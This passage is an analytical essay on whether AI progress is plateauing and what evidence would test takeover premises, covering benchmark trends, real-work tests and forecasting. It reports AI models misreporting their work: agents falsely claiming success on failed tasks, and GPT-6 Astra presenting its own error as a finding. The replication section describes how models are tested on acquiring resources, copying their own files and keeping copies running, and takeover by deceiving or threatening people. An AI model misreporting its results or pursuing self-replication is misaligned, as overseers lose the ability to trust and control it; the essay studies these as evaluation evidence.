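According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability had been gaining about 6 points a year. Extending the newer trend gives 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that week, scored 174, according to Epoch's 11 November newsletter. That score is at the top of the prediction interval and about five months ahead of the trend line.

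The same data suggest that a ten-month pause is too short to count as a lasting plateau. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Anyone who had defined a plateau as ten months without real improvement would have declared one at the start of 2024, shortly before the fastest growth in the series. A shorter pause came in the summer of 2026, when no new model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 for twelve weeks.

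A test for a long plateau would have to allow for weaknesses in the index. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates scores. Epoch also recalculates every model's score as new results come in, so a fair comparison between 2026 and a later year has to use the same version of the index for both years.

### METR's time horizon

METR tests each model on many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of task length, measured as the time a skilled person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that it comes from the same curve.

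GPT-5's reliability fell quickly as tasks got longer. It had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks that take 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply that each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. On a task that takes a person 16 hours, it would have succeeded about one time in six.

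METR's early estimate was that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months. In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold each year. The ECI implies a similar rate. When Epoch launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months.

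Forecasters who expected slower progress have mostly been wrong. *METR Time Horizons* included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by December, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought her guess was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

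The 95% confidence interval for that 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

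A tenfold increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improved steadily could appear to improve suddenly and then slow down only because of METR's choice of tasks.

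Both measures depend mainly on work whose results a computer can check. METR's latest update added tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Real work is a separate test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds far shorter horizons on it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) finds that no model met an employer's standard.

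### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

A quantity that grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling often follows an S-shaped logistic curve,

L(t) = K ÷ (1 + e<sup>−k(t − m)</sup>),

where K is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *m* is the midpoint, the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential K × e<sup>k(t − m)</sup>. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>k(t − m)</sup>).

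An e-folding is the time an exponential takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. Two e-foldings before the midpoint, the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or 0.88, so the S-curve is only 12% below the exponential. The table below shows how the curves separate with an early doubling time of 3.6 months, which makes an e-folding about 5.2 months. The middle column gives two quantities that are equal at every point on a logistic curve.

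| Time from the midpoint | Shortfall from the exponential, and share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6 months before | 5% | 3.8 months |
| 10.4 months before | 12% | 4.1 months |
| 5.2 months before | 27% | 4.9 months |
| At the midpoint | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 5.2 months after | 73% | 13 months |
| 10.4 months after | 88% | 30 months |

Suppose the best horizon is now 40 hours and the midpoint is 10.4 months away. The ceiling would then be about 336 hours, or roughly eight working weeks, and AI would never reliably complete longer tasks. Yet today's measurement would be only 12% lower than if growth were going to continue for decades. A difference that small can't be detected when the measured horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

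The doubling time is a better warning sign because it would have doubled by the midpoint. But estimating it requires several new models released over many months, and by the time the slowdown was obvious, the horizon could at most double again.

The best-known comparison of growth curves for AI progress, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), would have missed an S-curve because none of the eight curves it tested levels off. It fitted them to four measures of progress and judged each curve by how well it predicted the following six months of data. Three of the measures showed acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for other models, although several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts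 to write working code without outside tools. The comparison is good evidence that progress had sped up by April 2026, but it is no evidence about whether a ceiling lies ahead.

A run of separate S-curves can also look like one long exponential if a new method arrives whenever an old one levels off.

### Earlier claims that AI had hit a wall

This seemed to happen at the end of 2024. In November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Other press reports said people at AI companies were disappointed with their newest large models. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models, and in December its o1 model scored 142.7 on the ECI, more than seven points above any non-reasoning model of the time.

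GPT-4.5, which followed in February 2025, scored 137.6 on Epoch's index. That was two points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, even though Epoch used that score in fitting the line. On this measure larger pre-training runs were still bringing gains, though the index doesn't show how much each gain cost. GPT-4.5 had looked like further evidence of a plateau because it was OpenAI's largest model yet and scored five points below o1, a reasoning model.

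GPT-5 also disappointed some people in August 2025. Its time horizon beat the previous best, Grok 4's, by only 27 minutes. A commenter in tdo's thread called its 80% horizon strong evidence against the steep growth curve in the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress in 2025 did fall short of the scenario's pace, but it did not stop. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. He also observed that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, without getting a very large jump from it. Six months after GPT-5's release, the best horizon was about five times as long.

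The sceptics of late 2024 were therefore at least partly right about one method but wrong about AI as a whole. Their mistake is easy to repeat, because a disappointing model is visible at once, while the method that replaces it may still be a research project.

### Is progress speeding up?

The most detailed evidence about the current pace comes from a study of one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The study's estimate that the pace had doubled led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts.

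The estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

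Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Epoch's public scores provide a rough check. Anthropic's best public model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year, and then to 174 in November 2026, or 24 points a year, which is about 1.9 times as fast. For all companies together, the record rose at about 14 points a year from September 2024 to November 2025 and 21 points a year after that, which is 1.5 times as fast. These calculations use only a few models, each with a score uncertain by several points, but they agree well with METR's figures.

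METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. Chan and Huamani report that the evaluators found no bottleneck in computing power or data holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of this. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

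All this is strong evidence that no plateau had begun at Anthropic by October 2026, at least on well-specified tasks. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because if AI's help sped up progress, as METR thinks likely, then a slowdown in AI would also slow the research, which would slow AI further.

### Do systems trained on human data stop at human level?

Some sceptics predict that AI's ability will level off near that of the best humans. They argue that a model learns from what people have written and that training rewards it for matching that writing. If they are right, more computing power would bring AI closer to that level but never far beyond it.

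The argument is weaker than it sounds, even for a model trained only to imitate human text. If such a model learned everything in that text, it would know more than any one person and might combine ideas that no single person had put together. Companies also no longer rely on imitation alone. They also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer whether or not any human has found it.

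Mathematics has now provided a severe test of whether AI capabilities have plateaued. An OpenAI system solved the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the kind of theory physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages and that a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, has confirmed it. Both groups in the 2023 forecasting study had thought it unlikely that AI would solve a problem of this kind by 2030.

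Other results of 2026 support the same conclusion less strongly. The system that proved the quantum conjecture did so by its third day, but far fewer people had tried that problem, which had been open for 18 years. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The Fermat work is impressive mainly for its speed, since mathematicians had already proved the theorem.

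The Yang–Mills proof refutes the general claim that systems trained on human data can't exceed the best humans. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that they can't do so unless something can check their answers automatically. Lean can check mathematical proofs, just as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaZero had won, but nothing comparable exists for choosing a research direction or judging a philosophical argument. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring such arguments. If that remained true for many years while models improved rapidly at mathematics, it would be stronger evidence against superintelligence in Bostrom's sense than against AI reaching Carlsmith's threshold, because machines can test many results in science, engineering and hacking.

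### Limits of data, chips, power and money

A shortage of resources could slow AI progress even if the methods kept working. The clearest analysis is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The time horizon and the computing power behind it both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on training compute and on better algorithms, which companies find by using computing power for experiments. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 7.2 months, and if computing power stopped growing, the horizon would stop growing too.

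The model assumes that AI can't keep improving through better software alone, which is a major point of disagreement between proponents and sceptics. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is some evidence against a strict link between computing power and progress. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have used more computing power for experiments.

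Money is not currently scarce. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But growth in spending has to slow eventually. If annual spending started at $100 billion and tripled every year, it would exceed the world's output, roughly $120 trillion, within seven years. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that companies had expanded reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from so little. The next millionfold expansion would cost about a million times as much.

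Even someone who accepts the feasibility premise should expect growth in computing power to slow sometime in the 2030s, and AI progress may slow with it. A slowdown then would be weak evidence against the premise, because people who accept it and people who reject it should both expect one.

| Limit | Version of the feasibility premise it could hit | Why the damage might stop there |
|---|---|---|
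| Companies run out of useful human text | Current techniques will be enough | Models can also learn from attempts that a computer checks, and people learn from far less text |
| Chip factories can't keep up with demand | AI will arrive by an early date | Companies can build more factories, though this takes years |
| Power stations or local voters hold up data centres | AI will arrive by an early date | Developers can build elsewhere or wait |
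| Costs rise faster than revenue | People will build it at a price somebody will pay | A cheaper method could bring the cost down |

Local opposition could matter sooner than physical shortages of power. According to Linford, thirteen states account for 70% of the data-centre capacity that companies plan to add in the United States in 2028, and ten of those states elected governors in November 2026. None of the limits in the table counts against the weakest version of the premise, which is only about what natural law allows. The brain runs on very little power, so intelligence does not inherently require large amounts of it, even if today's AI systems do.

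### What would count from now on

If AI stopped improving today, the record of 174 would fall below Epoch's 90% range in about August 2027, assuming that range keeps rising at its present rate. That would be good evidence that the trend of 14 points a year had ended. If progress instead slowed to the earlier 6 points a year, the record would stay inside the range until about the spring of 2028.

A broken trend is much less than a plateau. Given that the index stood almost still for a year before its fastest growth, three years is a sensible minimum. A plateau that began now would count against the feasibility premise if all of the following were true from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029:

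- The ECI record rises by less than 6 points, compared with about 42 on the current trend.
- The best 50% time horizon less than doubles, compared with ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, on the current trend.
- The computing power that leading companies use for training and research at least quadruples.
- The tests still leave room for improvement, evaluators can include unreleased models, and no law or agreement holds development back.

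These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and people on either side could reasonably choose others, provided they do so before 2027 is well under way. Meeting these thresholds would refute forecasts that AI will surpass the best human researchers before 2030. It would also be substantial evidence that current techniques are not enough, and if the plateau lasted five years, to the end of 2031, that conclusion would be hard to resist. A plateau like this would weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because his date of 2070 leaves four decades for a new method. The ten-year test described earlier is better suited to claims about this century as a whole.

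## What would failure at autonomous real-world work show?

High test scores would be much weaker evidence for both premises if AI kept failing at ordinary jobs. At the moment, a model can do far better on tests than on real work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model completed only about a fifth of a set of real freelance projects as well as a paid professional had.

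Both premises require AI that can work for a long time without help. The feasibility premise covers nearly all cognitive work, much of which consists of projects where the worker must find out what the client wants, notice mistakes and judge when the job is done. A takeover would demand more, because people would not knowingly help an AI overpower them, and it would have to carry out a long campaign while they tried to stop it. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies can earn money and rent servers only if each can do a remote worker's job unsupervised. Even a gradual handover of control requires AI reliable enough that people stop checking its work.

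### How small errors add up

If an AI has a probability *p* of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*<sup>n</sup>. With 99% success per step, it would finish a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. With 99.9% it would finish 61% of the time, and with 99.99% about 95%. An AI that is right 99 times in 100 could therefore do very well in exams and still fail at almost every project of this length. Improving its success rate per step by less than one percentage point could be enough for it to finish almost all of them.

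People also make mistakes all the time, but they finish long projects because they catch most of them. If an AI repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its chance of finishing becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]<sup>n</sup>.

| Share of mistakes the AI repairs | Chance of finishing 500 steps at 99% success per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |

Fixing 99% of mistakes helps an AI as much as making 99% fewer. But an AI can't fix mistakes it doesn't notice, or irreversible ones such as sending money to the wrong account. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which AI agents carry out office tasks across several apps. In one analysis, Anthropic's Opus wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84%, and Google's Gemini in 91%. These figures exaggerate how often the models overlook mistakes in general, because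 they leave out tasks that succeeded after a model caught and fixed its mistakes. But they suggest that most of the remaining failures come from poor checking.

Developers can improve how an agent's work is checked without changing the model. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. It added a second agent that reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, and results improved. A failure by one model working alone is therefore not strong evidence about the limits of what AI can do.

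Long games also test whether a model can recover from mistakes, since a bad early choice makes everything afterwards harder. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their attempts at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Few jobs have rules as clear as a game's, so progress on real-world work could easily be slower.

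### Freelance projects

The broadest test of unsupervised work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers. The projects include work in architecture, product design, video, audio, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The AI succeeds if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

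In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it tended to succeed on cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI agents' work, corrupted files in 18%, and missing parts in 36%, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The success rate then rose quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 that November, and the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With only 240 projects, chance could move the top score by about six percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the increase since 2025.

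Some of the increase came from better conditions. By mid-2026 the evaluators were giving each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a reviewing agent. But GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% under similar conditions, so the model mattered too. Fable 5 did have a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50, because it cost more to run.

Without human judges, the index would also have overstated GPT-5.5's success rate. An automated judge put the rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, although it had been accurate on average for the older models that the researchers used to calibrate it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated image of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the image was supposed to depict was crude and misshapen. Tests that rely on AI judges may therefore make the newest systems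 look much better at real work than they are.

The Center for AI Safety also found that success did not fall as projects got longer, although the simple reliability calculation predicts that it would. Current models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or play-test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. On projects of this size, missing skills seem to matter more than accumulated small errors. If so, a kind of work that AI still can't do after many years would be more informative than a low average score. The finding is less relevant to jobs that last for months, since few of the projects are close to that long.

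A perfect score would not show that AI could replace remote workers, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks in this and similar tests are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job. A persistently low score would be more conclusive, because an AI that can't complete a well-specified project is unlikely to manage a vague one.

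### Trying to replace an employer's own staff

In a test closer to an actual job, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive. It got one attempt, with no human help.

In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, a flaw that careful work on the later steps could not have fixed. It then reported the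 missing answers as an important discovery about the models rather than as a result of its own mistake.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, were among those that fell short in Hong's November test. The tasks are a narrow sample because they come from a single small organisation. But the results are good evidence that a model can lead the best general index of AI ability and still be unable to do an ordinary research job by itself.

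However, the range of tasks AI can do is growing. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. He forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade, so his forecast can be checked then.

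### AI as an assistant and as a shopkeeper

AI that can't do a job alone might still make people much faster at it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR with 16 programmers, who did 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to make tasks 24% shorter, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% shorter.

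The result is weak evidence about autonomy, because the programmers stayed in charge throughout. METR (2025) was also concerned that people would wrongly conclude that AI tools were useless in general, when its other research had found AI completing tasks that take a person one or two hours. The trial matters more as a warning about testimony. If experienced users can think AI is saving them a fifth of their time while it is slowing them down, people's impressions of how much of their job AI can do are poor evidence for either side.

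METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. But between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other programmers refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR (2026) thinks that AI probably speeds up these programmers by more than the figures suggest, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to recruit the people who benefit most for trials like this, so a small measured benefit in future would not be good evidence that AI had stalled.

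A few experiments have put AI in charge of a business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the physical work. It lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still talk them into bad deals.

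*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found a similar weakness in simulation. Some models ran a vending machine profitably on most attempts, but every model failed on some, for example after misunderstanding when a delivery would arrive, and rarely recovered. The same model could do well on one attempt and fail on the next, which suggests that it had the necessary skills but could not use them reliably. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the results are relevant because a business, like an AI trying to gain power, has to cope with people who want to take advantage of it.

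### Could AI keep itself running?

An AI that people could simply switch off would find it hard to take over, so evaluators test whether models can replicate autonomously. *RepliBench*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, breaks replication into acquiring resources, obtaining the files that make up the model, installing a copy on other computers and keeping that copy running. The institute gave five models 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but on the hardest versions of the tasks it reached that level in only 9 groups. The models had particular trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat.

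The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave success rates above 60% for two newer models, though the institute still thought replication was unlikely to work in real conditions. Success at separate parts can make the whole task look easier than it is. An AI with an independent 60% chance at each of four parts would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

On the other hand, an AI that can keep trying doesn't have to be reliable. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. This is an important exception to the argument from small errors, but it applies only if attempts take few resources and failures don't alert anyone. A company that catches one fake customer will probably check later customers more carefully. The break-ins by AI models during cybersecurity tests in 2026 are evidence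 that models can enter other people's systems, but not that an AI could earn enough to cover its own costs for months.

Continued failure should be stronger evidence now than it would have been for the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting study, because AI's rapid improvement since then would make failure more surprising.

### Robots and driverless cars

AI is also improving at physical tasks, at least in simulation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid robot successfully in 61 of 100 attempts.

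Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The trial was a proof of concept in one kind of work. If the figure applies to each part, a robot that handled 500 parts a day would get about 20 wrong, so a person would still need to be nearby.

Driverless cars have a much longer record. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on forecasts of slow and fast AI progress, contrasts the roughly 20 years of work behind Waymo's cars with the three hours AlphaZero needed to surpass every human at chess. Unlike AlphaZero, Waymo had to learn from slow, careful trials on real roads. Its cars began taking passengers on freeways only after the essay appeared. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get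 around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Waymo's cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Fortune*. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So a system can be much safer than people on average and still misjudge a rare situation that most drivers would understand immediately. The freeway pause is good evidence that such situations can delay full autonomy even after decades of work, but weak evidence that AI can't learn to handle them.

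If AI surpassed people at nearly all digital work but robots remained clumsy for decades, the feasibility premise could still be true, because it concerns cognitive work. Much would depend on why the robots were clumsy, which researchers could test by having people operate the same robots by remote control. If people could do the work and AI could not, the obstacle would be in perception or planning, and it would count against feasibility. If people also failed, the hardware would be at fault.

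A lasting gap in robotics would weaken the takeover premise more, because an AI without capable robots would still depend on people for electricity and chips. It might nevertheless gain control by paying, deceiving or threatening them. This gap would therefore be strong evidence against the rapid extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but much weaker evidence against takeover as Carlsmith defines it.

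### A long tail of failures, or a shrinking one?

The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case Second Thoughts sets out, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that the tasks easiest to score are the least like professional work, so benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. A hospital software company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also argue that much of what workers know is unwritten, so AI can learn it only by doing the work, and that each round of improvement has to wait for people to adopt the last one.

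AI adoption has often been shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on supervising AI, partly because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be profitable. If they are right, that would count against the feasibility premise, because AI that always needs correcting is not far more capable than people, and against the takeover premise, because constant supervision gives AI fewer chances to take power.

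But slow adoption alone is poor evidence, because a hospital might refuse an excellent system for fear of lawsuits. Proponents can also reply that AI may adapt itself to a job, whereas older technologies required companies to reorganise the work, and that businesses that adopt it quickly may drive out those that don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling the model "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that is superb at some tasks and poor at others that seem easier.

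Proponents' best reply is that the failures are disappearing. The best agent's failure rate on the Remote Labor Index fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months, a drop of about 40%. If the rate kept falling by the same proportion every 13 months, it would be around 13% in early 2030. This projection is rough because evaluators changed how they ran the test, but the two sides can still disagree about it, since the sceptical view implies that the decline will slow sharply as the easier projects run out.

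### Which failure would be telling?

If AI still failed at the end of 2030 at jobs that take a skilled person about three months, that would be good evidence against early dates for the feasibility premise. METR's time horizon for software tasks is now about a working week, and it would reach three months in early 2029 even if it doubled only every seven months. Waiting until the end of 2030 allows almost two more years for AI to become as good at other kinds of work.

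For a severe test, evaluators would need new projects from many fields, human judges and the strongest available systems. They should give the AI plenty of computing power, a way to check its work and whatever answers a client would give a freelancer. If the best AI still completed fewer than one project in ten to a professional standard, while scoring almost full marks on written tests, that would refute forecasts that AI will replace the best human researchers this decade. It would also be strong evidence that current techniques are not enough. Someone who was 90% sure that AI far more capable than people would exist by 2050 might give this result a 10% chance if they were right and a 50% chance if they were wrong. Seeing it should lower their confidence to about 64%.

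A better test of the takeover premise is whether AI can support itself. In a controlled trial, evaluators could ask an AI to run an online business for six months, with real customers and some people trying to cheat it, and to earn enough to pay for its computing power. If no AI could do this by the end of 2030, despite serious attempts, Karnofsky's scenario would still lack its first step. An AI that wanted power before then would need human accomplices to keep it running, or would have to steal money or computing power.

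## Is there a ceiling on prediction near the human level?

In April 2025 the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy only over decades, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

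Their reason is that many events are partly random, so even the best possible forecaster would often be wrong. They call this unavoidable error "irreducible error" and think skilled people are already close to that limit. They think chess is different because people lose to computers mainly by being slow, and speed matters little in most real work.

If prediction does have a ceiling near the human level, the takeover premise loses some of its support. An AI seeking power would have to anticipate how governments, companies and ordinary people would respond to it over months or years. If it could not predict those responses much better than people can, greater intelligence would help it less, however good it was at mathematics.

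If the forecasting prediction failed, that would also refute the sceptics' own view. The prediction has no deadline but doesn't need one, because a single clear and repeatable win by AI would refute it. Its weak point is the word "meaningfully", because Narayanan and Kapoor admit they have not settled how much to allow for minor human failings, such as overconfidence.

### How forecasts are scored

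The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the day before the US elections of November 2026, the superforecasters who work with the company Good Judgment gave Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning the Senate race in Iowa. The prediction market Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.23, and Polymarket scored (1 − 0.43)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.32.

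Over 16 Senate races, the superforecasters' average score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, where lower is better, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Those figures assume that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished, but the superforecasters lead either way. Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of their lead. If Turek had narrowly lost there, about three-quarters of the lead would have disappeared, so 16 races are weak evidence of who forecasts better.

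The Brier score also gives irreducible error an exact meaning. Suppose the best estimate anyone could make of an event's probability is *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's average score on events like this will be

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

If *p* is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, this comes to 0.21 + 0.01. The 0.21 is irreducible, since even someone who correctly said 70% would average 0.21. Only the 0.01 is the forecaster's own error. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that good human teams have already made their own error very small. Nobody can observe *p* for an election, so the only way to refute this claim is to forecast consistently better than those teams.

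The value of *p* also depends on what a forecaster can find out. A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but anyone who has seen it land can name the result with much better than 50% accuracy. An AI that could read far more than a person might have a lower irreducible error on the same question.

### AI has caught up with the best forecasters

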